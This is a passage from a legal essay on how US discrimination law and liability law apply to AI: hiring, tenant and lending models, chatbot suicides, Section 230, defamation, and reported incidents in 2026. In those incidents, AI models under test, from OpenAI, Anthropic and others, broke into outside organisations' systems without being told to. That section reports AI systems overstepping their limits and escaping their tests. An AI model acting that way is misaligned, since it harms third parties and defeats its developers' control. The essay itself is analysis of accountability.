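This is a serious problem for the claim that discrimination law already covers AI, because the law applies here and the employer may still win at the second step. But the argument is strongest when a model predicts something the business plainly needs. An employer has a much weaker defense if its model predicts which candidates past managers liked, since imitating managers is not a business necessity. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replied in 2017 that statistical correlation alone should not satisfy Title VII, and that courts should ask whether the data and the model are sound enough to justify the harm. The statute's wording allows that reading, but courts have to be willing to adopt it.

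### Searching for a less discriminatory model

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Barocas, Kim, Emily Black and two other co-authors, offers a better reply, which comes from computer science. It starts from model multiplicity, the fact that developers can usually build many different models that predict almost equally well. These models make their mistakes about different people, so the disparities between groups can vary widely from one model to the next.

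Suppose the retailer trains a hundred versions of its model with small changes to the inputs and settings, and thirty predict turnover about as well as the original. The original passes Black applicants at 0.75 times the rate of white applicants, but for one of the thirty the ratio is 0.88. The retailer could have used that version and roughly halved the gap with practically the same accuracy, so it is hard to argue that the larger gap was necessary.

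That makes the third step of an impact case much more promising than it looked in 2016. A plaintiff challenging an older selection method had to think up a new test and argue about whether it would work. If the method is a model and the court orders the company to hand over the data, the plaintiff's expert can search for a better version and measure its results. Black and her co-authors argue that companies should have to do this search before they deploy a model, since they hold the data and can do it cheaply. Title VII doesn't clearly impose that duty, because its third step requires the plaintiff to produce the alternative.

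Barocas, Benjamin Laufer and Manish Raghavan have since pointed out that a model may look fairer on the data used to find it but not stay fairer with new applicants, and that no formula can determine how much accuracy a company should give up. They conclude that any definition of a less discriminatory algorithm needs some standard of reasonableness.

Upstart, an online lending company, agreed in 2020 to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm found approval disparities for Black applicants and proposed an alternative model that reduced them but appeared to be somewhat less accurate. Upstart objected to the loss of accuracy, and the monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax had Upstart's cooperation and access to its model, which most plaintiffs can't expect.

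Searching for a less discriminatory model also carries legal risk. The 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that few Black candidates had done well. A developer who adds points for Black applicants would almost certainly break the law. Choosing between two models is easier to defend if neither uses race as an input and no one has applied yet, because no identifiable person loses a score already earned. But the Supreme Court has not ruled on that practice, and cautious company lawyers may prefer that the company not search for alternatives.

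### An age limit, a tenant score and a student lender

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, brought its first widely reported case about automated hiring against iTutorGroup. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant had exposed the rule by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. In 2023 iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

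A spreadsheet could have applied the same rule, though headlines called this an AI case. The theory was disparate treatment because the alleged cutoff was age itself, so there was no statistical dispute. The case confirms that using software does not excuse discrimination, which few people had doubted, but it offers little guidance on models that learn their own criteria.

*Louis v. SafeRent* is much closer to the case of Reed, the tenant with the score of 540. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would pay much of her rent and a good reference from a longtime landlord. SafeRent's screening product gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application. Louis and another plaintiff argued that the score put Black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which made their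 rent more secure.

SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act to continue. The Justice Department's 2023 filing on tenant screening was a brief in this case. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, again without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organization had validated the score. The settlement therefore changed how the product treats other tenants, in addition to providing compensation.

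Massachusetts settled with the student loan company Earnest in July 2025. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, alleged that one of Earnest's lending models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, so the model would have penalized them for other students' defaults. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and that it automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest paid $2.5 million, denied the allegations, and agreed to test its models and report to the state.

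Campbell relied on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Massachusetts consumer-protection law. Brennen and colleagues list Massachusetts with California, Oregon and New Jersey as states that have said they can prosecute biased AI results as unfair or deceptive practices. The Earnest case gave that claim some support, although no court tested the theory.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case is still undecided. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and got none. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal job discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, so the suit raised the question of whether the law covers Workday, which said it was just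 a software vendor.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin concluded that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional function, such as rejecting candidates. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin found nothing in them that treats a software agent differently from a human one.

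At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers who buy it don't know this. The lawyer agreed that the employers could not then be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. Workday wanted her to leave this gap to legislators, but she wrote that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already provided one by using the word "agent". No judge has come closer to adopting the critics' position.

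Under this theory, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not seek out workers for its customers.

Mobley's claims of intentional race and age discrimination failed. He said Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about an effect is different from intending it. That distinction matters for nearly every AI case. Only the impact claims survived. Lin considered them plausible given Mobley's zero percent success rate over more than a hundred applications, the time of day the rejections arrived, and research on biased hiring data. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual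 allegations are true, so she had not found that the tools discriminate.

In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged forty and over to join an age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. She replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She also thought the applicants' cases were similar because they involved the same tool, which either disadvantaged older people or did not. If that reasoning holds, software could make discrimination easier to challenge in one respect, since a single investigation of a biased model might replace separate investigations of many biased recruiters.

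Workday next argued that only existing employees, not applicants, can bring impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin rejected that reading in March 2026, but the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits accept it. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may therefore have no impact claim, for reasons unrelated to AI. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

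In June, Lin again ruled mostly against Workday. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

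By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings in which Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse to certify further nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday's arguments are about evidence, and some are strong. The company says that for most of the 15,000 there is no proof that its AI features scored them. Employers choose which features to switch on, and Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

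Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and never analyzed age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. The missing ages may be less of an obstacle than they sound, since an expert could estimate age from details like the 1995 graduation date on Mobley's résumé. Without an opinion on causation, though, the plaintiffs would struggle to connect any disparity to the software. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Workday could win them without showing that its tools are fair, and thousands of applicants would then have to sue individually over jobs that may not be worth a lawyer's fee.

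### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. The order told federal agencies to eliminate the use of this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and to give low priority to enforcing laws that include it. It also told the attorney general to begin repealing regulations based on disparate impact and to consider whether federal law overrides similar state laws.

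The order mainly argues that disparate-impact liability treats almost any statistical difference as proof of discrimination, and that employers therefore balance their workforces by race to protect themselves. This overstates the law, since a disparity is only the start of a case and employers can justify their practices. But fear of lawsuits does influence employers. New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam partly because it expected Black candidates to sue.

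The EEOC's position has changed the most. It had published guidance on how hiring software can cause disparate impact under Title VII, and in 2024 it supported Mobley against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted guidance it had cited in the case. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII. They can still sue if the agency closes the charge, but they lose its free investigation and its power to demand documents.

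The retreat continued in October 2026, when the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had warned employers that blanket bans on people with criminal records could have a disparate impact by race. Screening software can easily apply such bans.

The agency has also given up a source of evidence. Since 1966, larger employers had filed annual reports on the race and sex of their workers. The EEOC used these reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations, but in July it proposed ending the requirement (Olson and Savage's *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026)). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the data could encourage employers to discriminate in order to look diverse. The commission finalized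 the change on December 8 by a vote of 2–1 (NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026)). The reports covered workers rather than rejected applicants, so they could not have settled a case about a screening tool, but they could have suggested which employers to investigate.

The EEOC may rescind the four-fifths figure next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines. Courts could still calculate the ratio without them, but future plaintiffs could have fewer records to examine, because the guidelines also tell employers to document how their selection methods affect different groups.

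The Justice Department went furthest, repealing the disparate-impact provisions of its Title VI regulations in December 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, such as universities, hospitals and police departments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private people could not sue under the disparate-impact provisions. Only the government could enforce them, so nobody can take over now that the department has withdrawn.

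The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This could matter a great deal for AI lending. The act doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows such claims, so lenders and courts have relied on the regulation.

### What an executive order cannot change

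A president can tell federal agencies which cases to bring and which of their own regulations to reconsider, but cannot amend a statute, overrule the Supreme Court or repeal a state's law. Disparate-impact rules that exist only in federal regulations are therefore more vulnerable to presidential action than those in statutes, Supreme Court decisions or state law.

| Law | Source of the impact rule | Who could remove it |
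|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | The statute's text since 1991 | Congress, or the Supreme Court on constitutional grounds |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | The statute's text, which covers tests that "tend to screen out" disabled people | Congress, or the Supreme Court on constitutional grounds |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's *Inclusive Communities* ruling of 2015 | Congress or the Supreme Court |
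| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | A 2005 Supreme Court ruling for employees; lower courts disagree about applicants | Congress or the courts |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Mainly Regulation B and lower-court rulings | The CFPB in part, and the courts |
| Title VI (federally funded bodies) | Agency regulations | The agencies themselves |

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Court relied partly on the act's ban on making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, a phrase that focuses on the result. It also required plaintiffs to show that a specific policy caused the disparity, which protects landlords from liability for imbalances they did not create. Brennen and colleagues think that withdrawing federal housing guidance may have little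 effect while this ruling stands. That seems right for lawsuits like the one against SafeRent, though the Justice Department is unlikely to file another brief supporting tenants.

Agencies can still weaken the law indirectly by withdrawing their interpretations of it. When Judge Lin decided that older applicants could bring disparate impact claims, she gave some weight to the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Judges do not have to adopt an agency's view, but a plaintiff who can no longer cite it has a slightly harder case.

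Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a February memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, applied the state's existing civil rights and consumer laws to AI. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that Connecticut has since added a statute, in force from October, that bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. But such a rule helps only people who already have a claim, and not every state allows disparate impact claims.

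The Supreme Court is the larger threat to disparate-impact law. Four justices dissented in *Inclusive Communities*, and three of the five in the majority have since left the Court. In *Ricci*, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is consistent with the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because it pushes employers to think about race. If the Court decides it is not, it could strike down Title VII's disparate-impact provisions on race, and possibly those in state laws, which no executive order can do.

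### How much depends on disparate impact

The iTutorGroup case doesn't depend on disparate impact, because the software allegedly applied an age limit that somebody had written into it. Without disparate impact, the plaintiffs in *SafeRent* would have lost their main federal claim, and Massachusetts would have lost its complaint about Earnest's use of college default rates. Mobley would have very little left of his race and age claims, since the court has already dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

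Brennen and colleagues find that most state insurance laws forbid only intentional discrimination, and that most states do not prohibit insurers from using data that closely tracks a protected trait. An insurer that may not ask about religion could therefore use a model that infers it from other data. Colorado banned such proxies in 2021, regulators in a few other states have issued guidance against them, and the Affordable Care Act forbids them in some health insurance decisions, but the practice remains legal in much of the country. The state laws against intentional discrimination make no exception for AI, so an insurer that deliberately used a model to charge people more because of their religion would break them. But they don't cover a model that produces the same result without anyone intending it.

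Officials and free-market writers who say that civil rights law already covers AI are right about hiring and housing today, largely because the law allows disparate impact claims there. Their statement is less secure for lending. If someone who agrees with them succeeded in abolishing disparate impact, the law would still prohibit an employer from programming in an age limit, but it would miss most of what can go wrong when a model learns from data.

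## Who is liable for what an AI system does

A plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim without proving intent, but the claim still needs a defendant, as any claim does. A court cannot order software to pay damages, so the plaintiff has to show that a company or a person is responsible for what the software did.

### A bereavement fare

Liability is sometimes easy to assign. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page with a rule against claiming the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,630 and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

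Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

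The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. The decision therefore leaves open whether such terms could protect a company that did submit them.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a higher court would very likely also hold Air Canada liable. The case involved one company, which ran the chatbot on its own site to tell its customers about its prices. Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement and could calculate his loss, and the claim required only carelessness. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT came out, so the program may have been a simple script.

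### Whether a chatbot is a product

The lawsuits over suicides raise the harder question of whether a chatbot is a product. Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product often has to pay for injuries even if it was careful. Judges developed this rule for things like cars and soda bottles, and they generally don't apply it to services or ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the publisher of a mushroom guide, although two readers who relied on the book had needed liver transplants. If courts treat a chatbot more like the book than the car, a bereaved family has to prove negligence.

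Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Setzer had allegedly become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems.

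Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction between design and expression "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point about some features, such as a chatbot staying in a romantic role with a child, which could be a design flaw, an expression or both. But a court can decide whether an app should have checked a user's age without judging the app's output. This still leaves a problem for families, because their most disturbing evidence is usually what the chatbot wrote.

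Goldman also argues that a missing age check can't be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one online. That is no longer true in general, since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in June 2025. The wider free-speech defense is still unresolved. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE considers her analysis cursory. A federal court in Illinois had already rejected similar claims about the game platform Roblox, partly on First Amendment grounds.

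No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled with Garcia and in four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Like Judge Lin's 2024 ruling in the Workday case, Conway's ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support the claims, and other judges can follow or ignore it.

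The main test is now a California case, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue.

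In February 2026 the California Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not decide any of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, filed on October 14, that will probably join the group. On the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had filed a similar case in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same legal claims in parallel.

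In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a California state court hears a case about the death of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams, whom he had killed (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Both cases include product liability claims, so two judges could reach different conclusions about the same user's conversations with the same chatbot.

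Courts can decide for themselves whether an AI system is a product, as many did when they held that electricity is a product once it reaches a customer's meter. But American product liability is mostly state law, so the answer could take years and differ between states. A legislature can act faster, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. Neither a state court nor a legislature can remove the First Amendment objection, which the Supreme Court will eventually have to resolve.

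### Section 230 and text that a model writes

An AI company might also try to claim the immunity that Section 230 gives websites. The 1996 act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The act defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

The immunity is strong when someone else clearly made the harmful material. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scam apps (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The plaintiffs may amend their complaint. Their case would have been very different if Google's own model had generated the investment scheme and recommended it to them.

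The argument against Section 230 immunity for AI companies is that a language model composes sentences that no user posted, and its developer trained it to do so. A company that is responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as a provider of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that AI-written text would fall outside the protection, although the Court did not decide the issue. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have taken the same view, but courts interpret the words Congress enacted and don't have to accept what its members say decades later.

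Defenders of immunity reply that a model only rearranges the training text and prompts that other people supply. Courts have protected search engines that automatically extract snippets from other people's pages, even when a snippet gave a misleading impression. Someone who asks a chatbot for a nasty poem about a neighbor is arguably more responsible for the insult than the developer is. Defenders also argue that without immunity, companies may block a great deal of lawful material to avoid lawsuits, and small developers may be unable to bear the risk. Congress had a similar worry about websites in 1996. But those websites could not read everything that strangers posted, whereas an AI company can test and change its own model.

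A 2008 appeals court decision offers a sensible way to decide whether Section 230 protects an AI developer. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say whom they would live with. The court held that a website loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done this with its questionnaire, but it kept its immunity for an open comments box. Under this test, a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a user's libel adds nothing unlawful, but one that invents a criminal record supplies the whole libel, and it is difficult to see why Section 230 should protect its developer.

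Each side can also weaken its own case by how it describes the output. A company that calls the output its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defense but practically gives up Section 230. Goldman thinks this may be why Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech, which let it avoid saying who the publisher was. The more plaintiffs describe the harmful words as the company's own creation, the more their claim concerns "ideas or expressions", which Judge Conway excluded from product liability.

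Plaintiffs can avoid some of these obstacles by suing over a product's design. In a tentative ruling in February 2026, a California judge found that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the state's claim that the app's features keep children scrolling (Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)). Plaintiffs could similarly argue that a chatbot's design manipulates users into long conversations.

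Courts can decide what "another information content provider" means in Section 230 without new legislation, because this is an ordinary question of interpretation. Congress could also settle it with a one-sentence amendment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230 immunity, but it did not pass. States cannot make this change, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law.

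### Fault in defamation

Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a false statement can go unpunished even when it is known which model produced it. In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint. The summary included a false accusation that Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl realized that the summary was false and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

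Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before trial, for three independent reasons. First, a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and ChatGPT's earlier statement that it could not open the document. Second, Walters had suffered no loss. Third, he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He did not prove that it was careless, and because nobody at OpenAI knew about the statement, he did not meet the higher standard for public figures, who must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it.

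Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a model that it knew would produce false statements. Judge Cason rejected this because it would have made the company liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent them. Walters also had no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. A later plaintiff could have a stronger case with an expert who compares error rates across models, or with proof that the company received a complaint and still let the model repeat the false statement. The ruling therefore gives OpenAI only limited protection against later claims, especially if someone believes the false statement and acts on it, for example by turning the victim down for a job.

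Courts can develop the carelessness standard case by case, as Dickinson and Volokh suggest. But neither courts nor legislatures are free to drop the knowledge requirement for public figures, because the Supreme Court based it on the First Amendment in 1964. If a chatbot falsely calls a politician a criminal, the politician would have to show what someone at the company knew, and in most cases no one there will have known anything about the statement.

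### When a model enters someone else's computer

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had caused an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported the week before (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests, and Meta and Google reported incidents of their own. In each case, the company was testing a model and nobody had told it to attack the victim.

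The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the Justice Department's policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized "at the time of the defendant's conduct". Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson he would not pursue a charge under the act as it stands.

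Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained why this seems wrong at a Senate hearing on September 30. He said that if the reports on the Hugging Face incident had "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent", they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession.

When employees commit crimes as part of their jobs and to benefit the company, federal courts treat their intent as the company's own. An AI agent is not an employee or a person, so if an agent replaces the employee, there is no employee's intent to attribute to the company. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer with long experience of hacking cases, made this point to TechCrunch, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026). Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, similarly doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to its developer (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal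 accountability*, 2026).

Courts have already dealt with a program that went further than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that crashed computers across the early internet. He said he had not meant to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter the computers, and the law did not require him to intend the damage. The ruling is of limited help to prosecutors because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI apparently wanted its models to stay inside the test.

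Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The act is a poor fit for that theory because the reckless damage it punishes must follow intentional access.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, thinks the first company could say it did not know that its agents might do this, but after the second, third or fourth incident "we can't say that anymore". This is a convincing argument that a company was careless, but knowledge in criminal law has to be more specific. A carmaker is not guilty of murder just because it knows that some of its cars will kill people. Prosecutors would have a better case if managers believed that a test was very probably connected to the internet and deliberately avoided checking, because courts can treat such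 willful blindness as knowledge.

British law has much the same gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized (HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026). In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether Parliament should make it an offense to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

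| Rule | State of mind it requires | Would a test that went wrong qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking law, unauthorized access | Intentional access, with awareness of the facts that made it unauthorized | Probably not |
| US hacking law, reckless damage | Intentional access, then recklessness about the damage | Probably not |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorized | Probably not |
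| Negligence | None, since carelessness is enough | Quite possibly |
| FTC Act, unfair practices | None | Possibly, if it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury |

Victims can also sue under the US hacking law, but they must prove a violation, including the required intent, and they cannot use that law to sue over "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. State negligence law has no such exclusion, so it is probably a victim's best option if the victim can persuade a court to compensate a purely financial loss.

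Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because the traditional rule makes a tiger's owner liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was securely locked. Judges have extended similar strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives. They could also extend it to tests of powerful agents, though they have usually been slow to add new activities.

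Existing liability law helps only if someone sues. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he did not want to sue OpenAI over its agents' attacks, though he thought companies should be held accountable for such incidents. Someone else has now sued OpenAI over the attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open question (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Iowa, one of the eight states that sued in October, included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

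A legislature has to fix any gap in criminal liability, because federal judges cannot create crimes and they resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

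"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is a low threshold for sending someone to prison. Nearly every capable model can now hack, so the developer's conviction would depend almost entirely on what precautions a jury considered reasonable. A narrower crime of recklessly releasing or testing software that breaks into other people's computers would cover the worst cases. It would not have to mention AI, so it might also satisfy Bailey, who told Johnson that hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

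### Judging a company when its software has no intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so rules that depend on intent may let companies escape liability by using software in place of people. Their basic principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. They would therefore hold the companies that design and use AI to objective standards, which do not require proof of a state of mind. A court would compare a company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, or in some situations hold it to a stricter duty. The law could also presume that a company intends the foreseeable results of what its program does.

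The proposal works well in civil law, which has used objective standards for centuries. In a case like Walters's, a court would examine how the company trained and tested its model and whether it responded to known errors. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest protecting companies that take reasonable steps to prevent infringement, such as filtering outputs. The proposal is harder to accept for serious crimes. People imprisoned for hacking normally chose to hack, and a presumption of intent would treat an engineer who misconfigured a test as if they had made the same choice.

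Another approach is to decide whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach". It matches how people talk and does not require treating software as a person. It is also quick to apply to the break-ins, since a human who did what the models did would almost certainly face charges.

LawAI's main objection is that the comparison will become strained. Agents may soon copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The *Walters* case raises a more immediate difficulty. A human who wrote that Walters was an embezzler might have been lying, careless or honestly misled by a good source. The law treats these three people differently, and a jury told only to imagine a human writing the same words would not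 know which of them to imagine.

The test also doesn't determine who pays. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and some scholars want to extend this rule to AI agents. But the rule requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. LawAI therefore proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. This would make the theory consistent, but a legislature could get most of the practical benefit by making companies liable for their agents' conduct as if employees had done it. Courts could probably do this themselves in civil cases.

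Some claims need neither solution, because the relevant intent belongs to people at the company. Erie Meyer told The Capitol Forum that the case against the tobacco company Philip Morris depended on what executives knew about the danger and whether they hid it, not on how a cigarette works. Meyer would look for the same kind of evidence at AI companies, such as promises about safety work that managers never expected to keep. The state suits make a similar accusation about OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Such evidence could prove that a company deceived the public, but not that it intended a particular break-in.

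### Developers, deployers, users and their contracts

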